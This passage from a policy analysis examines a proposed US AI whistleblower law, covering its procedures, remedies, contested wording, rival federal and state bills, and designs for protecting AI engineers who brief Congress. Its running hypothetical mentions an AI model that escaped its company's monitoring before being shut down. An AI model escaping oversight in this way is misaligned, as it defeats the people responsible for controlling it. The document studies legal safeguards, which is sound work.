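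A worker who faced reprisal would complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the aviation law's procedure and apply its contributing-factor test. If the department issued no final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If the AI engineer lost her job on 3 March 2027 and complained on 8 April, like the aircraft engineer in the earlier example, she could go to court in early October, while the aircraft engineer would have to keep waiting for the department.

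Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint, and the aviation law's 90-day limit would probably apply. The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the reprisal, or three years after the worker learns the relevant facts, with a limit of ten years in all cases. The Legal 500 presents the six years as the time she has to file a claim, but a worker who relied on that figure could miss the deadline for the complaint and lose her claim.

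An employee who won her case under the bill would get her job back with her seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

No contract or company policy could waive a worker's rights under the bill, and an employer could not force her into arbitration before she sought a remedy. But the bill does not clearly stop an employer from starting its own arbitration over a broken promise, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams. The worker would have to argue that the employer's claim was retaliation.

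### Where the engineer's protection is uncertain

An engineer is more likely to reach a committee aide than a senator, but the bill lists only members and committees as recipients. New York's section 740 also lists their employees. A judge would probably accept that an aide receives information on the committee's behalf, and if the committee had opened an investigation, the engineer could rely on the clause about assisting investigations. The aide could remove much of the doubt by having the chair request the information in writing.

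Her forecast is more likely to be protected under this bill than under most whistleblower laws, because the bill covers dangers that AI "may pose". But if the company has not begun to plan a model, it can hardly have failed to respond to a danger from it. Her position would be strongest if the company had started training the next model and her managers had refused to improve the monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity would probably be too general to be protected, because it did not identify a particular failure.

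The bill does not protect advice on a draft law unless the advice also reveals a danger or a violation. If a senator asks an engineer whether a proposed computing threshold is too high, her answer may reveal neither. The bill protects helping an investigation, but testifying at a hearing on the draft might not count as that. The nuclear whistleblower law, by contrast, expressly protects testimony about a "proposed provision".

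The outcome is harder to predict when the company has already responded to the danger. After the engineer's team shut down the escaped model, the company might add an alarm and consider the matter closed, while she still thinks the monitoring is too weak. Her claim could then depend on whether it was reasonable to think the company's response inappropriate, a word the bill does not define.

### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

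The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, wants Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. Its July 2026 proposals, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), argue that the phrase is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and that courts would need years to settle its meaning. The initiative fears that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

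They are right about the uncertainty but overstate the burden of proof when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The bill requires only a reasonable belief in each. A judge who thought the company had responded well enough could still rule for an engineer who had good reason to think otherwise. But the engineer would have to defend two beliefs instead of one, and her employer would know much more than she did about how it had responded.

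There is also a case for keeping the phrase. Companies test advanced models partly to find dangers, and a good tester may find many. Without the phrase, the bill could protect her for taking a serious finding to Congress even while her company was withholding the model and fixing the fault. The phrase gives companies a reason to fix dangers quickly, and makes clear that a worker can criticise her employer's safety measures, as the engineer wants to do.

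This argument works better for reports to regulators than for briefings to legislators. A regulator may not need to act on a danger that the company has dealt with, but a lawmaker deciding whether to require better monitoring could learn a lot from an accident that a company narrowly avoided. Congress could protect reports of a danger and, as a separate category, reports of a company's poor response to one.

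### Outside evaluators, equity and penalties

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect outside evaluators who examine a developer's models under a written agreement. An evaluator at METR might discover that a developer had reported only its favourable test results. The bill already seems to stop METR from dismissing her for telling Congress, because METR pays her, but it does less to stop the developer from demanding that METR take her off the work. The proposed amendment would extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation whose contract gives it influence over her work.

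Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many of them because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the section to cover subsidiaries.

One proposal would make double back pay expressly include shares and similar compensation. It cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If a court left out the equity, double back pay for a year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would have earned anyway. Including it would raise the total to about $1.1 million. Courts have not settled whether back pay covers unvested equity, and one has held that stock options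 are not wages.

Another amendment would presume that an employer who took action against a worker within 90 days of a protected report did so because of the report, unless the employer proved otherwise. California already has a similar rule. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. If the law protected her objections, the presumption would make OpenAI prove its explanation. The rule could also tempt a worker who expected to be fired for poor performance to make a report first, or lead employers to delay retaliation until the 90 days had passed.

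The bill imposes no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to $10,000 for an individual and 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation, per violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could therefore pay $50 million, far more than a year of an engineer's back pay. They also propose prison sentences of up to one year for people who knowingly and wilfully retaliate, rising to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since many AI safety reports would concern such a danger, the higher maximum could apply often. They expect the prison sentences to deter managers rather than lead to many prosecutions, but including them might also lose the bill votes.

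Several of their other proposals would help the engineer more directly:

- If her employer withdrew its support for her visa in retaliation, the government would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending.
- Companies could not use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports, even if they never enforced those agreements.
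- She could report breaches of state AI laws as well as federal ones.
- The government could ask a court to protect her job while her case continued, which would help if the company ignored a preliminary order to take her back.

### Attempts to pass the bill

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Whistleblower organisations and AI groups supported the bill, including the Government Accountability Project and Encode AI, according to Senator Coons's office (2025). Senator Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back it (Senator Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, listed no action after the referral.

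That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to attach nearly identical text to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They praised it for adding contractors, although S. 1792 already covered them. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and the public debate was mostly about chip exports to China. It is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment.

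In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, so the attempt evidently failed. No public account seems to identify who objected or why. Senate leaders often check for objections privately, which lets a senator stop a bill without explaining why.

Other AI bills met open opposition that month. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required advanced AI systems to have a "kill switch". Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety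 bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection also stopped a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

Grassley's bill does not require companies to build anything, so Paul's argument does not apply to it directly. But a senator with similar concerns might object to the bill's breadth, because it would create new employment claims against many employers that do not develop AI.

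### Rival bills and state law

Obernolte, who leads the House version of Grassley's bill, also wrote a much larger proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and they released the 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also protects whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and credit the draft with similar strengths only "to an extent". Those strengths include protecting reports based on reasonable beliefs, whether made inside or outside the company, and banning forced arbitration.

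The draft's safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would let a new Commerce Department official license organisations to assess AI companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). News summaries of the bill do not mention protection for employees. The FRONTIER Act could still help them if Congress also passed S. 1792. A developer that hid a reportable incident would be breaking federal law, so an employee could report an "AI violation" without having to prove a danger.

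The draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. State rules on the use of AI would remain in force, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Trahan's office as saying that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

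The override may or may not remove SB 53's protection for employees. California put that protection in its Labor Code, but it applies only to frontier developers, so a court could treat it as employment law or as part of the state's regulation of AI models. If the override covered the protection, the engineer could lose her clearest right to report a catastrophic danger when no law had been broken. New York's section 740 would be more likely to remain in force because it applies to every industry.

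The override could also leave employees with fewer violations to report. If developers no longer had to obey the RAISE Act, missing its 72-hour reporting deadline would not be a violation. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act now protects employees who report breaches of the state's AI law, but that protection would mean little if the AI law no longer bound developers. New federal duties might replace some of the state ones, and California's section 1102.5 already protects reports of federal violations. Employees would lose the most if Congress removed the state duties before the federal ones took effect.

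Trahan has since begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. SB 53's protection for employees would then probably survive unless Congress enacted a stronger one.

These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they pass first. The Senate's wider talks on AI safety had stalled by late September, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Grassley can reintroduce his bill in January, but he will need a Democratic committee chair to take it up. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster,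 so they will need Republicans like him.

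## Should protection extend to AI employees who brief lawmakers?

Hardly anyone has argued in public that AI companies should be free to punish employees for reporting dangers. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold noted that Grassley's bill had met no substantial pushback from industry. Protection for briefings is harder to defend than protection for reports of danger, because a briefing may also contain forecasts, opinions and advice on a bill. The objections to protecting briefings come mostly from supporters of protection who anticipated them, lawyers who advise companies, and employers who made similar complaints about earlier witnesses.

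### The case for protection

Supporters point out that employees learn of dangers first. The Legal 500 calls them the "first line of defense" for public safety. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the political action committee Guardrails Alliance, said that without clear regulation, insiders are "a crucial factor in keeping the rest of us safe", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, and someone had also told lawmakers, they could have asked about the company's monitoring in time.

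Many dangers also arise without anyone breaking the law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose test shows that users could prompt its new model to plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold considered it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. California has since banned misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its threshold for such a risk is so high that the company might still be acting legally. LawAI had proposed that California protect reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

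Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed its main financial whistleblower laws after the collapse of Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. They want Congress to protect AI employees before a comparable disaster.

Lawmakers also need help before they legislate. Grassley has said that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the AI industry. Luskin, who quotes him, argues that authorities depend more on insiders when an industry has few rules. A senator choosing a computing threshold for a new law, for example, would want to know what engineers expect the next model to do. But most supporters of whistleblower protection don't ask Congress to protect that conversation. Bullock and Arnold accept that Grassley's bill would probably not cover fears of "highly speculative future harms". The nuclear whistleblower law is broader in this respect because it protects testimony about a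 proposed provision.

The argument most likely to persuade opponents of regulation is that a ban on retaliation requires little of companies, since it doesn't delay products or prescribe safety tests. Bullock and Arnold think this may be why two libertarian-minded commentators, Dean Ball and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to SB 53 while it was still a bill. The ban itself does require little, although a company would also have to revise its contracts, train its managers and sometimes defend itself in court.

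### Trade secrets and help for attackers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. A competitor that learns how a company built its latest model saves the cost of working it out. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to rivals with impunity. Secrets are also hard to keep in Congress. House committees published Jensen Huang's interview within days, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a debate or hearing, so a company could not sue a senator who read its code aloud in committee.

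Bullock and Arnold reply that Grassley's bill protects reports of danger only if they go to appropriate officials or stay inside the company. That restriction limits leaks by the employee but not by the people she tells. A better reply is that many warnings contain no secret worth stealing. The safety engineer can say that a model escaped and that the monitoring was too weak without describing how either was designed, just as the physicists of 1945 could criticise a bill without explaining how to build a bomb. The objection is much stronger once a committee wants to check her account, because it will need logs and test results.

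Some details could also help attackers. If the model escaped through an unknown flaw in common software, anyone who learned about the flaw could exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have had similar concerns in April 2026, when they briefed House staff about their hacking models in classified sessions. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. An engineer could likewise tell lawmakers immediately that a flaw exists but give the details only to people who can fix it. That would not work for every danger, since no software update can make instructions for a biological weapon harmless.

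### Mistaken accounts and political opinions

An engineer who saw one alarming test may not know that another team repeated it and got a different result. She may also have a grievance. Critics of whistleblower laws worry that poor performers will make false claims to avoid dismissal (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017, *Whistle-Blower Protection*). If a senator repeats the engineer's mistake on television, the company may lose customers before anyone corrects it.

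Supporters answer that employees are protected only if they reasonably believe what they report. A committee can also question an employee's colleagues, ask the company for its records and refer deliberate lies to prosecutors. But these checks work only if the committee uses them, and a member who wants a dramatic hearing has little reason to seek out witnesses who might contradict the employee. However, a committee that hears only from company representatives also gets a partial account, and is less likely to notice what is missing.

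Some witnesses may present policy views as inside knowledge. Noelle Metting's managers and Frances Haugen's former employer made similar complaints. An AI researcher who tells senators to halt the training of new models may impress them because she has trained one, but that experience gives her no special insight into economics or relations with China.

The people questioning an AI employee can largely distinguish her evidence from her opinions by asking separately what she saw, what she expects and what she wants Congress to do. Her estimate of the chance of disaster deserves more weight if she can name the tests behind it. Barring employees from giving opinions would also be one-sided, since companies regularly recommend policies to Congress.

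### Who speaks for the company

Companies have a reasonable interest in choosing who speaks for them. An investor or regulator might mistake an engineer's remark about the next model for a company plan, and employees could give lawmakers conflicting accounts of the company's plans. Postmaster General Winton Blount made a similar argument for his 1971 order to postal workers.

GAO's opinion in the Medicare case suggests a reply, because GAO distinguished giving Congress information from speaking for the government. An engineer could similarly give lawmakers information while making clear that she speaks only for herself, and a law could require her to say so. American companies already lack complete control over their employees' contact with lawmakers. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that federal labour law protects employees' joint appeals to legislators about their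 interests as employees. This protection excludes supervisors and would not clearly cover a warning about dangers to the public.

Company lawyers also worry that employees will bypass internal channels. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that large government rewards may make it harder to encourage internal reports. If an engineer goes to a senator first, the manager who could have shut the model down may not learn of the problem until later.

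The SEC's experience suggests that employees bypass internal channels less often than companies fear. Although the SEC pays for tips, it has reported in several years that roughly four in five of the employees it rewarded had first raised their concerns internally. Grassley's bill offers no reward and also protects internal reports. New York's requirement to tell a supervisor first addresses this concern more fully, but it makes it hard for the employee to stay anonymous.

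### The cost of litigation

No business group seems to have published a detailed objection to the cost of Grassley's bill, but employers commonly object to new employment claims on this ground. The bill is so broad that a small hospital might have to defend a claim by a nurse who had criticised its AI system. A company pays its lawyers even if it did nothing wrong, and it could recover very little from someone who made a frivolous complaint. Some managers may keep a poor performer to avoid a dispute.

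Bullock and Arnold think it highly unlikely that such a law could significantly hinder innovation. The aviation figures offer some support, because an industry with hundreds of thousands of workers produces so few complaints. However, workers could also be filing few complaints because they don't know about the law or don't trust it. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for AI. Congress could reduce the burden by covering only AI developers and their contractors, but the nurse would then lose her protection.

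### Whether audits and incident reports are enough

Some lawmakers and companies prefer to rely on outside checks. OpenAI and other companies signed the voluntary *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* in September 2026, and one of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and outside verification, and Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing, according to Saxena.

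None of them appears to have argued that audits make whistleblower protection unnecessary, but someone could make a good case for this. Auditors can examine every company in the same way, keep secrets under contract and look for problems that no employee has noticed. A legislature with their reports would not have to depend on an engineer being brave or aggrieved enough to come forward.

But auditors need access and honest answers. Koch replies that under a voluntary system, a company can share what it wants and hide the rest. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Nolan (2026) similarly concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

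Compulsory audits would help, but companies would still know more than their auditors. In research on corporate misconduct, Sussek writes that auditors, regulators and investors probably uncover only a small share of it. If a company withheld a test result from its auditor or missed a reporting deadline, an employee might be the only person able to tell a legislature. Employees and auditors are therefore more useful together, provided the company can't punish employees for helping.

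### What studies of whistleblowers have found

Employees uncover many frauds that auditors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries. According to a newer figure from EY, a consultancy, tips uncovered 43 per cent of frauds, more than three times the share found by internal audit. Both sources count only the frauds that someone discovered.

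Evidence on whether protection increases reporting is less direct. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees made more workplace safety complaints. The regulator, OSHA, also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were sound. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. The increase in complaints matters because employees trigger more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

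Whistleblower laws may also deter misconduct. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) estimated that the law made accounting fraud 12 to 22 per cent less likely at companies newly exposed to its incentives, compared with companies already subject to similar incentives under state laws. But the Dodd-Frank Act combined protection with rewards, so this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of protection. FREE Policy Briefs argues from American evidence that protection without rewards may produce too few reports. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a review of research from Europe and the United States, concludes that rewards are a stronger incentive but can have unwelcome side effects.

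*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested protection itself in a laboratory experiment, with less encouraging results. Participants reported more misbehaviour when they had protection, as the researchers had expected, but detection and deterrence did not improve as predicted. In the 2017 version of the paper, the researchers attributed this to false claims. Easily obtained protection increased both truthful and false reports, and the false ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Stricter protection, based on facts rather than beliefs, reduced the problem. The 2020 version adds that false claims were not the only cause.

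This raises a concern about Grassley's bill, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe. But an engineer who calls a senator risks her career, so she has more reason than a participant in a laboratory experiment to think before making a false claim.

The evidence on financial fraud applies only partly to AI employees who brief lawmakers. Fraud breaks a known law, usually leaves records that an investigator can check, and often produces money for a government to recover, whereas a forecast about an unreleased model would not lead to any recovery. Luskin reports that whistleblowers' tips led to the recovery of nearly $53 billion, around 70 per cent of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023.

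Workplace safety is a closer comparison, because workers often report a hazard before it hurts anyone. But an inspector can check a broken machine within days, while a senator might wait years to learn whether an engineer's forecast was right. Unemployment benefits also replace very little of an AI engineer's pay. The finding that people report more when they have less to lose is the most likely to apply. If so, protection would bring lawmakers more reports of incidents, but nobody can tell whether it would bring them better forecasts, because no study appears to have measured how protection affects briefings to legislators.

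### What AI employees know about reporting

AI employees might not use a protection they don't know about. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports interviews in which many current and former employees of frontier developers did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One employee admitted being "not well-informed" about the procedures and found it uncomfortable to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". An employment claim would do little for that person, because it is much harder to prove that a manager has stopped assigning someone interesting work than to prove a dismissal.

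The people who agreed to these interviews may be more worried than their colleagues, so the findings cannot show how common such distrust is. The problem also exists outside AI. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees in general are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has since developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so it includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. No results appear to be public yet.

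These employees are not easy to reach. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but those rights do not include briefing a legislature.

### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to protect employees who speak to lawmakers. The first column follows Grassley's bill. The second resembles the Lloyd-La Follette Act but would cover private employees.

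| Question | Claim for reporting danger | Protection for any information given to a legislature | Protection only under subpoena | Closed session without managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Employees, former employees and contractors | Anyone who works or has worked for the company | Only people a committee summons | People a committee invites or summons |
| What may they say? | Specific dangers and breaches of law | Anything relevant, including forecasts and advice on bills | Whatever the committee asks about | Anything relevant, including technical details |
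| How do secrets stay safe? | The employee may tell only listed recipients | Lawmakers decide, unless the law adds conditions | The committee can question her in private | Only members and cleared staff attend |
| Who enforces it? | The employee, through the Labor Department and the courts | The employee, if the law lets her sue; otherwise prosecutors | The committee or prosecutors, unless the law lets her sue | The committee, which can punish leaks by its staff but cannot reinstate her |

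Luskin would extend the claim available to employees who report danger to those who report breaches of their company's own safety protocols. She says this change would have protected complaints about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. An employee can prove that her company skipped a required test more easily than she can prove a danger, but the change might encourage companies to write vaguer protocols.

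Protecting any information given to a legislature suits briefings best, because employees would not have to separate facts from forecasts before speaking to lawmakers. It is also the easiest form of protection to abuse. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could call a senator about almost anything related to AI and then claim retaliation. Presuming that any dismissal within 90 days of the call was retaliation would make this problem worse, so it would be better to require the employee to prove that the call contributed to the dismissal.

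Companies would probably find protection under subpoena the easiest to accept, because it leaves private calls unprotected. But a committee cannot subpoena an engineer it has never heard of, and she would have to risk her job to contact it first. The protection would also depend on which party holds the majority. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey's joke that Democrats will need to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas in 2027. If Democrats held the majority, a Republican senator who wanted to hear from the engineer could not offer her this protection.

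Closed sessions protect secrets better than the other designs, and the House deposition rule already keeps managers out. But a security clearance covers government secrets and does not by itself create a duty to protect a company's code, so committee staff would have to sign separate confidentiality agreements. They would also need enough technical knowledge to question an engineer. A single AI committee could hire a few such specialists. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, had not ruled out such a committee, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

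### How they could work together

Congress could combine the designs by protecting more sensitive information under stricter conditions. The engineer would first call a committee aide. The law would protect whatever she said about the incident, her forecast and any pending bill, as long as she spoke for herself, said nothing she knew to be false and left out technical secrets. The aide could write down her concerns and ask the chair for a closed session.

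The chair could then issue a friendly subpoena, which would give the engineer a defense if she were accused of breaching her non-disclosure agreement. In the closed session, she could explain how the model escaped and show the committee the logs she was entitled to use. The committee would question her managers on another day, without revealing her account to them first. It could publish its conclusions but would keep code and unfixed security flaws secret.

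If the company dismissed her, she could bring a claim under the contributing-factor test, whichever stage she had reached. She could still bring the claim for reporting danger if she had gone to a regulator or her manager instead. Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone who lawfully helps a colleague make a disclosure, including a teammate who checked her figures before the session.

This arrangement would reduce companies' control over their employees' contacts with lawmakers, but would protect their secrets better than a general right to disclose anything. It would not stop every leak, since members of Congress could still repeat what they heard. The engineer might also trust only a member of the minority party, who could take her first call but could not convene a closed session. Congress could fix this by letting the senior minority member of a committee convene one with a willing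 witness, without giving the minority subpoena power.
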